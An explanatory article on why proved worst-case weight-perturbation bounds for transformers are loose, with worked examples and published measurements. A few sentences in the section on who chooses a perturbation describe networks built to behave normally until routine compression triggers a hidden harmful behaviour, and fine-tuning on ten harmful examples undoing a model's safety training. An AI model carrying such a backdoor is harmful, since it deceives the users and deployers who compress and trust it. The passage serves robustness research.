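# Why worst-case weight-perturbation bounds for transformers are loose, and how the sensitivity of trained models can be measured

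## What it means for a bound on weight changes to be loose

Many ordinary operations slightly change a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Engineers round them to save memory, train them further on new data, or store them on hardware that cannot hold them exactly. A weight-perturbation bound is a proved upper limit on how much the network's output can change when its weights change by a given amount. For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, standard proofs often give limits many orders of magnitude above any change that anyone has observed. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) reports a closely related limit, on the response to changes in the input, of 10^264 for one of its trained transformers. Researchers call such bounds loose, a term that covers two different situations.

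### What a transformer computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's computation as a running sum. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which starts the token's *residual stream*. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

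Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head computes how much the current token should draw on itself and each earlier token, averages their vectors in those proportions, and applies weight matrices before and after this averaging. Feedforward layers process each token's vector separately, applying a simple nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications. A normalisation step rescales the vector before it enters each layer. An unembedding matrix converts each token's final vector into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities.

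### The size of a change

A *weight perturbation* is any change to a trained network's weights, whatever its cause. We can measure one in a layer with four weights, whose matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Given the input (1, 1), the layer returns the logits 3 and 4. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Here it is 4, reached when (0, 1) becomes (0, 4). The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5. A perturbation that adds 0.125 to both weights in the first row and subtracts 0.125 from both in the second has an absolute size of 0.25 in the Frobenius norm and a relative size of 0.25 / 5, or 5%.

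Small changes to individual weights add up. Random noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, as Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. For a model with 8 billion weights and σ = 0.001, that length is about 89. Hardware researchers often use relative noise, which multiplies each weight by one plus a random number of standard deviation σ. σ is then roughly the Frobenius norm of the perturbation divided by that of the weights.

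The *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number K such that the output never moves by more than K times the change in the weights (or in the input, if that is what varies). For the four-weight layer and the input (1, 1), K is the length of the input, √2 ≈ 1.41. The perturbation above changes the weights by 0.25 and moves the logits from (3, 4) to (3.25, 3.75), a distance of about 0.354, which is exactly K times the weight change. Any number larger than K is also a valid limit and is called a *Lipschitz bound*. The exact constant is hard to compute for real networks, so researchers use bounds instead.

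The *margin* is the gap between the logit of the chosen answer and that of the runner-up, here 4 − 3 = 1. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a perturbation can overturn a correct answer only if √2 × K × (its size) is at least the margin, where K is a Lipschitz constant. The √2 allows for one logit falling while the other rises. In the example, the threshold is 1 / (1.41 × 1.41) = 0.5. This threshold is exact, since doubling the perturbation above makes both logits 3.5. If we could prove only that K ≤ 1,000, the theorem would guarantee the answer only against perturbations smaller than 0.0007. A loose bound that overestimates K by some factor shrinks the guaranteed range by the same factor.

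### Scoring the change in output

The size of the output change also depends on how it is measured. In the example, the logits move by 0.354, and after softmax the probability of the favoured answer drops from 73.1% to 62.2%. The *total variation*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, is therefore 0.109. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio of old to new probabilities weighted by the old ones, is 0.026. The *loss*, minus the log of the right answer's probability, rises by 0.16 if the favoured answer is right and falls by 0.34 if the other is. Benchmark accuracy does not change, because the top answer is the same.

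The scores also grow at different rates. Halving the perturbation roughly halves the total variation, to 0.052, but reduces the KL divergence to a quarter, 0.0064. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) explains that for small changes KL is half the variance of the logit shifts, so it scales with their square, whereas the margin changes in proportion to the shifts. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or perturbed copies and measured the *flip rate*, the share of positions at which the top token changed. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05. The ratio of flip rate to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts, so KL figures from different texts are hard to compare.

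Accuracy can hold steady while many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested quantized models, whose weights have fewer bits than the originals. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, because the switches in each direction mostly cancelled. Models tend to have small margins on the questions they get wrong, so wrong answers change more often than right ones. With one 4-bit method, 13.2% of Llama2-70B's wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam changed, against 5.0% of its right ones. With four options per question, a third or more of the wrong answers that change become correct.

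Pruned models can also have the same KL divergence but very different accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence (0.10) and almost the same flip rate on school mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. KL predicts accuracy better when it is very small. In the noise experiments of *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01, then declined roughly linearly as KL increased.

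Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme split between overall scores and individual outputs in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They changed the weights of a partly trained 76.8-million-weight model by a nominal 10^-5, then trained the changed and unchanged copies for 200 more steps on identical data. Validation loss was nearly the same, but the copies' top predictions differed in 35.7% of cases. Only 0.8% of their generated texts matched, since one early difference alters everything after it. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers differed, although both copies scored 56.0%. Further training amplified the initial difference, so the result doesn't show that a 10^-5 change has this effect immediately. The same perturbation at a later checkpoint changed none of the 200 answers.

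### Who needs to know

People who compress models want to know how much they can round or prune the weights without changing the outputs too much, and people who fine-tune models want to know whether old abilities will survive new training. Analog chips do arithmetic inside the memory and so hold each weight only approximately. Their designers need to know how much noise a model can tolerate, because that determines how precise the hardware has to be. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of noise on a 16-chip system at a relative noise level of 0.15. The loss of two small language models rose by about 1%, while Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. This contrast is not evidence that larger models are more fragile, because the measures differ as well as the models. A single wrong token can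 ruin a worked solution but hardly affects an average loss.

In *certified unlearning*, researchers deliberately add noise to a model's weights to make it statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw certain data. The proof determines how much noise is needed. Dolgova and Stich show that a standard method reduced a small image-recognition transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, partly because the proof allows for any starting weights, including random ones. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) replaces a worst-case assumption about the curvature of the loss with a bound that depends on the data, and obtains the same certificate with less noise and a more accurate model. These proofs bound how far the weights could differ when the training data differ, not how the output responds to the weights. A loose bound can still reduce accuracy, because it requires more noise in the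 weights and the output responds to that noise.

Safety researchers want to know whether a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will still refuse after its weights change. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that weight noise and quantization can both weaken such training. It defines a robustness gap as the average loss under random weight noise of a chosen size, minus the loss without noise. Because the gap averages over random changes, it doesn't measure the harm an attacker could do by choosing the changes deliberately.

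### Bound slack and the worst-to-typical gap

Suppose a proof shows that weight perturbations of a given size change an output by at most 1,000. The most harmful perturbation of that size changes it by 10, and a random one changes it by 0.01. *Bound slack* is the ratio of the proved limit to the true worst case, here 100. The *worst-to-typical gap* is the ratio of the true worst case to the effect of a random perturbation, here 1,000. An experimenter who compares the proved limit with the effect of random noise measures only the product of these ratios, 100,000, and cannot tell how much each contributes.

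Slack comes from the proof, so a better proof can reduce it without changing the model, though computational hardness limits how far. Researchers usually can't compute the true worst case for a large transformer, so they bound it from above with a proof and from below by searching for harmful perturbations.

The gap between the worst and typical effects of a perturbation is a property of the model, so no proof can remove it. Much of the gap comes from the number of weights. When a change is small, an output responds only to the part of the perturbation that lies along the output's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The worst perturbation lies entirely along the gradient, while a random perturbation of d weights typically has only 1/√d of its length in that direction. In the four-weight example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can shift the margin by 1 at worst, and a random one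 of that size shifts it by about 0.5. For 8 billion weights, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 89,000, but it applies only to a single output and only while that output changes linearly with the weights.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of direction in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Along random directions, benchmark scores of models with 7 to 8 billion weights stayed flat up to some distance, a region they call a basin. Along a direction they found by optimisation, scaled to the same length, the models had lost every ability tested at the smallest step they plotted. The flatness depends partly on which score is used, since measures based on the probability of the right answer changed smoothly over the same range.

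Which of these cases applies depends on whether anyone chooses the perturbation. Nobody chooses the errors of an analog chip. Compression follows rules, but Felicio found that the usual methods shift margins much as random noise does. Relative to KL, the shifts were between 0.915 and 1.005 times those from noise. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that matter for the new data, and Chen and colleagues found that its effects lie between the random case and the worst case. An attacker can choose a harmful perturbation. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

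An attacker can also choose the model and leave the perturbation to someone else. Evans and Tanner built networks that behave normally until a user applies routine compression, which triggers a harmful behaviour hidden in the weights. The fact that other models tolerate ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source will tolerate it too.

### How input sensitivity enters

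*Weight sensitivity* is how much a model's output changes when its weights change, and *input sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the input changes. They are connected because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Changing the first weight matrix by ΔW changes that layer's output, and so the input to the remaining layers, by ΔW times the input x. If the remaining layers have input Lipschitz constant K, the final output changes by at most K × ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the change and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. For example, if K = 20, ‖ΔW‖ = 0.05 and ‖x‖ = 1, the output changes by at most 1.

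In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) turn this rule into a general recipe in which, when one module feeds another, the weight norm of the first is multiplied by the input sensitivity of the second. They also observe that the one-layer bound on the change in a layer's output, ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖, is fairly tight when ΔW is a training update, because such updates line up with the layer's inputs. Random noise does not line up with the inputs in this way.

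An inequality also runs the other way. Ma and Ying (2021) derive it in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Let g be the gradient of a single output with respect to the first layer's result, Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has length ‖g‖ × ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖ × ‖g‖. Dividing one by the other gives

input gradient ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × weight gradient.

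In the four-weight example, with the margin as the output, the weight gradient has length 2. The input gradient has length 5, just under the limit of 5.66. Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the two gradients in small image classifiers, and note that transformers also have the form their derivation requires.

Low weight sensitivity therefore implies low input sensitivity, as long as the first matrix is not too large and the inputs are not too small. The converse is false. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) describes three networks of different widths that had the same decision boundary and the same robustness to input changes but quite different sensitivities to weight changes, with the larger networks tolerating larger changes. The first implication also needs care, because in some networks doubling one layer's weights and halving the next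 layer's changes the weight gradients but not the output. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) removes all changes of this kind and then proves, under some assumptions about the model, that low sensitivity to the remaining weight changes still limits the average input sensitivity.

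## Theory: how a worst-case bound is derived, layer by layer

A worst-case proof tracks the error from a changed layer up through the network. At each layer, it assumes that the perturbation adds as much new error as its size allows, and that the layer amplifies the error from earlier layers as much as its weights allow.

### A plain feedforward network

In a network with m layers, layer i multiplies its input by a matrix Wᵢ with spectral norm sᵢ, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU maps zero to zero and never increases the distance between two vectors, so the layer stretches its input by at most sᵢ. Suppose a perturbation adds ΔWᵢ to the matrix, where the spectral norm of ΔWᵢ is at most rᵢ × sᵢ. The number rᵢ is the relative perturbation, measured here in the spectral norm.

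Let h be the original input to layer i, and h + e the input that arrives once the earlier layers have changed. Before ReLU, the layer's result moves by

(Wᵢ + ΔWᵢ)(h + e) − Wᵢh = (Wᵢ + ΔWᵢ)e + ΔWᵢh.

The term with e is the inherited error after it passes through the changed weights, and its length is at most sᵢ(1 + rᵢ)‖e‖. The term with h is new error, and its length is at most rᵢsᵢ‖h‖. Since each earlier layer multiplies the length of its input by at most the layer's norm, ‖h‖ is at most s₁s₂⋯sᵢ₋₁‖x‖, where x is the input to the network.

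To see how the errors add up, divide the error after layer i by s₁s₂⋯sᵢ‖x‖ and call the result qᵢ. The two limits then combine into qᵢ ≤ (1 + rᵢ)qᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ, which is the same as 1 + qᵢ ≤ (1 + rᵢ)(1 + qᵢ₋₁). There is no error before the first layer, so q₀ = 0, and after m layers

change in output ≤ s₁s₂⋯sₘ × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)⋯(1 + rₘ) − 1] × ‖x‖.

The first factor is the norm product. The bracket is the relative error, which grows like compound interest.

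Suppose a network has 24 layers, each with a weight matrix of spectral norm 2, each matrix changes by 1%, and the input has length 1. The error after the first layer is at most 0.02. The second layer amplifies this to at most 2 × 1.01 × 0.02 = 0.0404 and adds up to 0.04, for a total of 0.0804. After 24 layers, the bound is the product of the norms, 2^24 or about 16.8 million, multiplied by 1.01^24 − 1, or about 0.27. This gives about 4.5 million times the length of the input. Almost all of this comes from the product of the norms. The same perturbation gives a bound of 0.27 if the spectral norms are 1, 2.7 if they are 1.1, and about 4,500 if they are 1.5.

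No proof that uses only the spectral norms can improve on this formula, because some networks reach the bound. If every matrix is twice the identity matrix, every perturbation adds 1% of its matrix, and the input has no negative entries, then the output moves by exactly the amount in the formula. This network's output is 16.8 million times as long as the input, so the change is only 27% of the output. Another network with the same spectral norms can have a far shorter output, but the formula gives it the same limit of 4.5 million times the input's length. Any slack in the bound for a particular model therefore comes from properties of the model that its spectral norms don't capture.

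The norm product came into this literature from work on why large networks perform well on data they have not seen. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a limit on test error that grows with the norm product divided by the margin. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) reached a similar result with a shorter proof in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Their proof adds random noise to the weights, so they needed a lemma that limits how much a weight perturbation can change the output. The lemma holds when every rᵢ is at most 1/m, and it replaces the bracket above with e × (r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + rₘ), where e ≈ 2.718. In the 24-layer example it gives 10.9 million instead of 4.5 million. Later perturbation bounds were modeled on this lemma, although its purpose was to compare whole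 families of networks, not to predict how rounding would affect one of them.

A proof can also use facts about the particular input. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the change in the margin when every weight in a layer may move by up to ε, which resembles rounding. Each output of the changed layer then moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Each later hidden layer multiplies the error by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. The bound includes no norms for the layers before the changed one, because it uses the inputs that the changed layer actually receives. For the four-weight layer with input (1, 1) and ε = 0.125, the bound is 2 × 0.125 × 2 = 0.5, which is exactly how much the perturbation in that example reduced the margin.

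This precision is lost in deeper networks. The row sums still multiply, and in a layer with 1,024 inputs a row sum can be up to 32 times the spectral norm. When all layers change at once, Tsai and colleagues add one such term per layer, and must replace the measured values with those of a network whose weights have already changed.

### Attention

A feedforward layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but an attention head also multiplies token vectors by each other. The head's query and key matrices combine into a single matrix A, which gives tokens i and j the score xᵢᵀAxⱼ. Softmax turns each token's scores into proportions, and the head averages the token vectors in those proportions and multiplies the result by a value matrix V. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that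 no finite number bounds the ratio of output change to input change across all inputs.

A three-token example shows why. Let each token be a single number, let A and V equal 1, and let the tokens be a, −a and 0. The third token's scores are all zero, so it draws equally on all three tokens and its output is 0. If the third token rises from 0 to a small value t, its score for the first token becomes ta and its score for the second becomes −ta. Its attention shifts towards a and away from −a, and its output rises by about (2a² + 1)/3 times t. This factor is 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

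The same problem affects weight perturbations, because errors from earlier layers change the inputs to attention. A perturbation ΔA of the head's own weights also changes each score by xᵢᵀΔAxⱼ, which grows with the lengths of both token vectors. A finite constant therefore requires a limit on those lengths.

Normalisation supplies one. RMSNorm divides each token vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned offset at the end. Either way, the vectors that enter attention have a maximum length R that depends only on the learned scales and offsets. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens of length at most R, one attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

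√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here A includes the usual division of the scores by the square root of the key dimension. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R all equal 1, it is 122 for 1,000 tokens and 245 for 4,000.

Some inputs do produce this growth. If all n tokens attend almost entirely to the same token, and that token moves by a distance δ, then each of the n outputs moves by about δ, and the output as a whole moves by about √n × δ. When V is the identity matrix, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every length up to a threshold. The threshold is exponential in a quantity they measured at about 100 to 1,000 in GPT-2 and BERT, so real texts are far shorter than the threshold.

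The upper and lower limits grow at the same rate with the number of tokens, but they differ widely in size. If ‖A‖R² is 100 and V is the identity, the upper limit for 1,000 tokens is about 11,000 and the lower limit about 16. The true constant could lie anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of roughly 700. The factor R⁴ causes most of the difference, and Castin and colleagues show that when R is very large, this factor drops out for all but exceptional inputs.

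Most inputs are also far from the worst case. The local Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to small changes around one particular input. If all the tokens are identical and V is the identity, this constant is 1 at any length. On real text in GPT-2 and BERT, Castin and colleagues found that it grew roughly as the fourth root of n, so a text 16 times as long was only about twice as sensitive. They then constructed inputs for the same models on which it grew as the square root of n. Both the proofs and the measurements cover GPT-2's masked attention, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

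*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo et al., 2024) derives a bound directly for a single input X. It lets the input change by up to ε and splits the resulting change in the output into two parts. In one part, the token vectors change while the attention proportions stay fixed. This part is linear, so the largest singular value of a known matrix gives its exact maximum. A cruder bound would add up the norms of the individual heads, as if the worst input change for one head were also the worst for all the others.

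In the other part, the proportions change. Havens and colleagues bound this part using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, which is higher than necessary. The resulting bound grows with the size of X, which they see as a reason why transformers need normalisation. For image-recognition transformers whose other layers they restricted to be 1-Lipschitz, the bound was small enough to certify some predictions against small changes to the image. A search for harmful changes gave results consistent with the bound.

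Both papers study changes in the input. A weight-perturbation proof can use their results to bound how much later attention layers amplify an error, but it must also bound the error that changed weights create within an attention layer.

### Residual connections and normalisation

If a layer computes the function g and the residual stream holds the vector h, adding the layer's result gives h + g(h). Suppose g is 1-Lipschitz, so it never enlarges a change. A change of size δ in h can still change g(h) by as much as δ, and if the two changes point the same way, the sum changes by 2δ. Twenty-four such additions give a worst-case factor of 2^24, or 16.8 million, the same as in the feedforward example. A transformer makes two additions per layer, one for attention and one for the feedforward part, so the factor for a 24-layer model is 2^48, or about 280 trillion.

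The doubling occurs only if g(h) moves in the same direction as h. If g(h) = h, every addition doubles the change, and if g(h) = −h, the change vanishes. A proof that uses only the Lipschitz constant of g cannot rule out the first case. Havens and colleagues avoid some of this looseness by including the residual connection in the matrix whose largest singular value they compute, so they measure the size of the sum instead of adding 1 to the size of the attention term, as the cruder method does.

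The effect of normalisation on the bound depends on the length of the vectors in the stream. Ignoring its learned scale, RMSNorm divides h by its root mean square, so it also divides small changes to h by that number, and it removes any part of the change that points along h. With normalisation before each layer, the new vector is h + g(norm(h)). If g is 1-Lipschitz and the root mean square of h is 10, each addition multiplies a change by at most 1.1 instead of 2. Over 24 additions, the bound is about 10 instead of 16.8 million. If the root mean square is 0.1, the bound is a factor of 11 per addition.

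A bound for all possible inputs has to allow for very short vectors, where normalisation enlarges changes most. Implementations add a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical value of 10^-5, normalisation can enlarge a change by up to 316 times, which is too much for a useful bound when it applies at every layer. For a particular text, we can use the measured vector lengths in the residual stream instead, but the bound then holds only for that text and only while the perturbation leaves those lengths roughly unchanged.

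The last normalisation also limits the total change. After RMSNorm with a scale of 1, a vector with d entries has length √d, so two such vectors differ by at most 2√d. For d = 4,096, no change to the earlier weights can move the logits by more than 128 times the spectral norm of the unembedding matrix. A norm-product bound above this limit gives no information about the logits.

### The modular norm

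The repeated doubling depends on how the network adds its layers together, so adding them differently can prevent it. Large and colleagues designed a transformer this way, along with a measure of weight changes called the modular norm. They wanted to train networks of different sizes without searching for a new learning rate each time.

"Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm" treats a network as a tree of modules, each with a sensitivity and a norm for its weights. A module is well-normed if, for small changes, a change in its weights moves its output by no more than the norm of that change, and a change in its input moves its output by no more than the sensitivity times the size of that change. When one module feeds another, their sensitivities multiply. When two modules work side by side, their sensitivities add. A residual connection and the module beside it each have sensitivity 1,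 so together they have sensitivity 2, which is the doubling in the worst-case bound.

Each module also has a mass, which sets the share of the output change that its weights may cause. To find the modular norm of a perturbation, one multiplies the norm of each module's weight change by the sensitivities of the modules that follow, divides by the module's share of the mass, and takes the largest result. If the modular norm is 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.1, and a module with a quarter of the mass contributes at most 0.025.

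This way of measuring does not by itself prevent exponential growth. If each of 24 blocks doubles a change, the modular norm multiplies a perturbation of the first block by 2^23, about 8.4 million. Large and colleagues therefore arrange for every block to have sensitivity 1. In a network with m blocks, they replace h + g(h) with the weighted average

(m − 1)/m × h + 1/m × g(h).

If g has sensitivity 1, so does the average, because (m − 1)/m + 1/m = 1. Any number of these blocks in a row also has sensitivity 1. However, each block reduces the original token vector's contribution to the stream. In a 24-layer transformer with 48 blocks, each block scales the incoming stream by 47/48, so by the end the original token vector has shrunk to about 36% of its size.

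Attention also needs a change. Standard attention divides the dot product of a query vector and a key vector by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. If the entries have a root mean square of at most 1, the dot product can reach d, so the score can reach √d. Large and colleagues divide by d instead, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. They prove that attention is then well-normed with sensitivity 1, as long as the query, key and value vectors all have a root mean square of at most 1. They also show that no such bound is possible with √d. Because queries, keys and values all depend on the same input, their three sensitivities add up to 3, so Large and colleagues multiply the output by 1/3.

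This bound does not depend on the length of the text. Castin and colleagues add up the squared changes over all tokens and take the square root, so if moving one token shifts n outputs by the same amount, the total change is √n times that amount. Large and colleagues measure only the token that changes most, and an average of vectors that each move by at most δ also moves by at most δ. The square-root growth therefore depends on how one measures the change.

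Dividing by d also limits how strongly attention can favor one token. With d = 64, the standard scores range from −8 to 8, so one token can receive up to about 9 million times as much attention as another. Dividing by d keeps the scores between −1 and 1, which limits the ratio to at most 7.4. In a text of 1,000 tokens, no single token can then receive even 1% of the attention. To pick out one word, a model has to make its query and key vectors longer, which violates the condition behind the proof.

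Similar conditions apply throughout the network. A linear layer is well-normed only if its matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and its input has a root mean square of at most 1. (The layer includes a factor that corrects for differences between the number of inputs and outputs.) Large and colleagues start training from matrices that meet this condition, but do not enforce it afterwards. Normalisation layers are only approximately well-normed, and only when their inputs already have a root mean square near 1. The sensitivity Large and colleagues assign to the nonlinear function GELU holds for inputs with a balance of positive and negative entries, but other inputs can produce a higher sensitivity. The modular norm therefore gives an estimate of a trained model's sensitivity, and gives a proven bound only if someone checks or enforces these conditions.

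Averaging still helps when the weights exceed the limit. Suppose training raises the sensitivity of g to 4 in each of 48 blocks, as two matrices of spectral norm 2 would. An averaged block then has a sensitivity of 47/48 + 4/48, or about 1.06, and all 48 together have a sensitivity of about 18. With ordinary residual connections, each block would have a sensitivity of 5, and all 48 together would have a sensitivity of about 4 × 10^33.

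These limits describe small changes, for which the output changes approximately linearly. Large and colleagues also bound the second derivatives, which determine how quickly the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, and prove that with averaged connections this bound does not grow with depth either. In their experiments, the best learning rate stayed about the same as they made small GPT-style models wider and deeper. This supports the modular norm as a guide to training, but the experiments did not compare the bound with the largest output change a perturbation can cause.

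### Bounds for a whole transformer

Standard transformers use neither averaged connections nor scores divided by d, and proofs about them still contain a factor for each layer. A recent example is Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Let η be the largest change in any single weight, and let K be a Lipschitz bound for one block as a function of its input. The proof shows that

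change after block i ≤ K × (change after block i − 1) + C × η,

where C × η limits the error that the block's own weights create. This has the same form as the feedforward argument: the block enlarges the old error and adds some of its own. After m blocks the total is at most (1 + K + K² + ⋯ + K^(m−1)) × C × η, which Zoubeirou a Mayaki simplifies to a constant times K^m × η. With K = 2 and 24 blocks, the sum in brackets is 16,777,215.

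The constant C is also large. It grows with the length of the text and the number of attention heads, and it contains the width of the feedforward networks raised to the power of their depth. For two layers of width 4,096, that power is 16.8 million. The lemma assumes that the router sends every token to the same experts before and after the perturbation. When the router scores two experts almost equally, a tiny weight change can switch its choice, and the output may then jump by an amount the lemma does not bound.

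Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, write out the factor for each layer in full. Their transformer corrects errors in transmitted data, and their model of it leaves out residual connections and normalisation. Every additional layer multiplies the bound by

√P × v × f₁ × f₂ × (1 + 2ab²).

P is the largest number of positions that any position may attend to, and b is the largest norm of any token vector. The constants v, f₁, f₂ and a are upper bounds on the spectral norms of the value matrix, the first and second feedforward matrices, and the combined query-key matrix, respectively. In the last bracket, the 1 comes from the token's role as a value and the 2ab² from its roles as a query and a key.

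If all these limits equal 1 and each position attends to 1,024 others, the factor is 32 × 3 = 96. For 24 layers, the formula raises this factor to the power 23, which gives about 4 × 10^45. A plain feedforward network whose matrices all have norm 1 would have a norm product of 1, so attention alone accounts for the growth in this transformer.

Constants this large matter little in the proofs for which researchers derived them. Both papers bound the gap between performance on training data and on new data by counting how many noticeably different networks a range of weights contains. Only the logarithm of the constant enters that count, and the natural logarithm of 4 × 10^45 is about 105. A bound on the output change itself, however, contains the full constant. Even if every other factor in Zhang and colleagues' formula equalled 1, the formula would guarantee an output change of less than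 1 only for weight changes smaller than about 3 × 10^-46. That is below the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit floating-point format can store, which is about 1.4 × 10^-45.

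## Computed bounds beside the behaviour of trained transformers

Few researchers have computed a bound for a trained transformer and also measured how the same model behaves. Newhouse and colleagues, whose bound of 10^264 introduced this subject, did both for a series of small language models. Their bounds limit how sensitive a model is to changes in its input rather than its weights, but a weight-perturbation bound contains much the same factors, because later layers amplify the error from a changed layer.

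### Transformers with capped weight norms

Newhouse and colleagues wanted to choose a model's Lipschitz bound before training it. They capped the norm of each weight matrix (the spectral norm, corrected for the matrix's numbers of inputs and outputs) and enforced the cap after every training step. One method, spectral normalisation, rescales the whole matrix until its norm meets the cap. Another, the spectral hard cap, lowers only the singular values above the cap. A soft version uses a smooth formula that shrinks large singular values the most. The models were trained with Muon, an optimiser whose updates all have the same spectral norm. Each step can therefore raise a matrix's norm by at most a known amount, so the researchers could calculate how strongly to shrink it afterwards.

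The models use the modular norm's averaged residual connections and its attention scores divided by d. They omit normalisation layers so that every operation has a finite Lipschitz bound, and they use GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289.

Computing the bound takes two steps. The first finds an upper limit on the length of a token's vector, measured as a root mean square, at each point in the residual stream. The embedding starts each vector at a length of at most 1. A feedforward block can multiply the length by at most the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289, and an attention block by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices. With 24 residual connections, the limit after each block is 23/24 of the previous limit plus 1/24 of the limit on the block's output.

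The second step follows a small change in the input through the same blocks. Each block multiplies the change by at most 23/24 plus 1/24 of the block's sensitivity. For a feedforward block, this sensitivity is again the product of the two norms divided by 1.1289. For an attention block, it also grows with the vector lengths from the first step.

If every norm is 1, the bound stays at 1 at any depth, as in the modular norm. If every norm is 2, one attention block and one feedforward block can together lengthen a vector by a factor of 1.24, so after 11 such pairs it can be 11 times as long. The attention terms in the bound depend on the square of this growth, so the first attention block can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 1.6, but the twelfth by up to 83. The bound for all 24 blocks is about 1.7 trillion.

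Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million weights on internet text and compared them with a well-tuned baseline that has no caps. They also trained their own version of *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an image-recognition transformer design that replaces the standard components that have no finite Lipschitz constant. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest activation (a number passed between layers) over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

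| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no caps | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| *LipsFormer* version | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Cap of 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap of 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Cap of 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalisation | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

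The model with a cap of 1 has a bound of 10, mostly from a factor of 8 that scales its logits. It predicts far worse than the baseline. The model with a cap of 16 matches the baseline, but its bound is 10^264 and it needed four times as much training text (2.8 billion tokens against 0.7 billion). The same design failed to train without a cap.

The activations of the capped models are far smaller than the bounds allow. If every matrix in the last model has a norm of 16, the first step of the calculation allows vectors of length up to about 10^25. The largest entry in the test batch was 160, so no vector in it was longer than that. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that their bounds may be loose.

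Small activations do not show how much slack the bound has, because a Lipschitz constant measures how steeply a function's output can change, and a function with small outputs can still be steep. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1 but has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. The test batch also covers only ordinary text, while the bound covers every possible set of input vectors. Measuring the slack would require finding the model's actual slopes at inputs chosen to make them as steep as possible.

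The bounds also rank the models differently from their largest activations. The soft-capped model's bound is 10^154 times smaller than that of the model with a cap of 16, but its largest activation is almost twice as large. Among the three models with a cap of 8, the one with the highest bound ranks second by largest activation.

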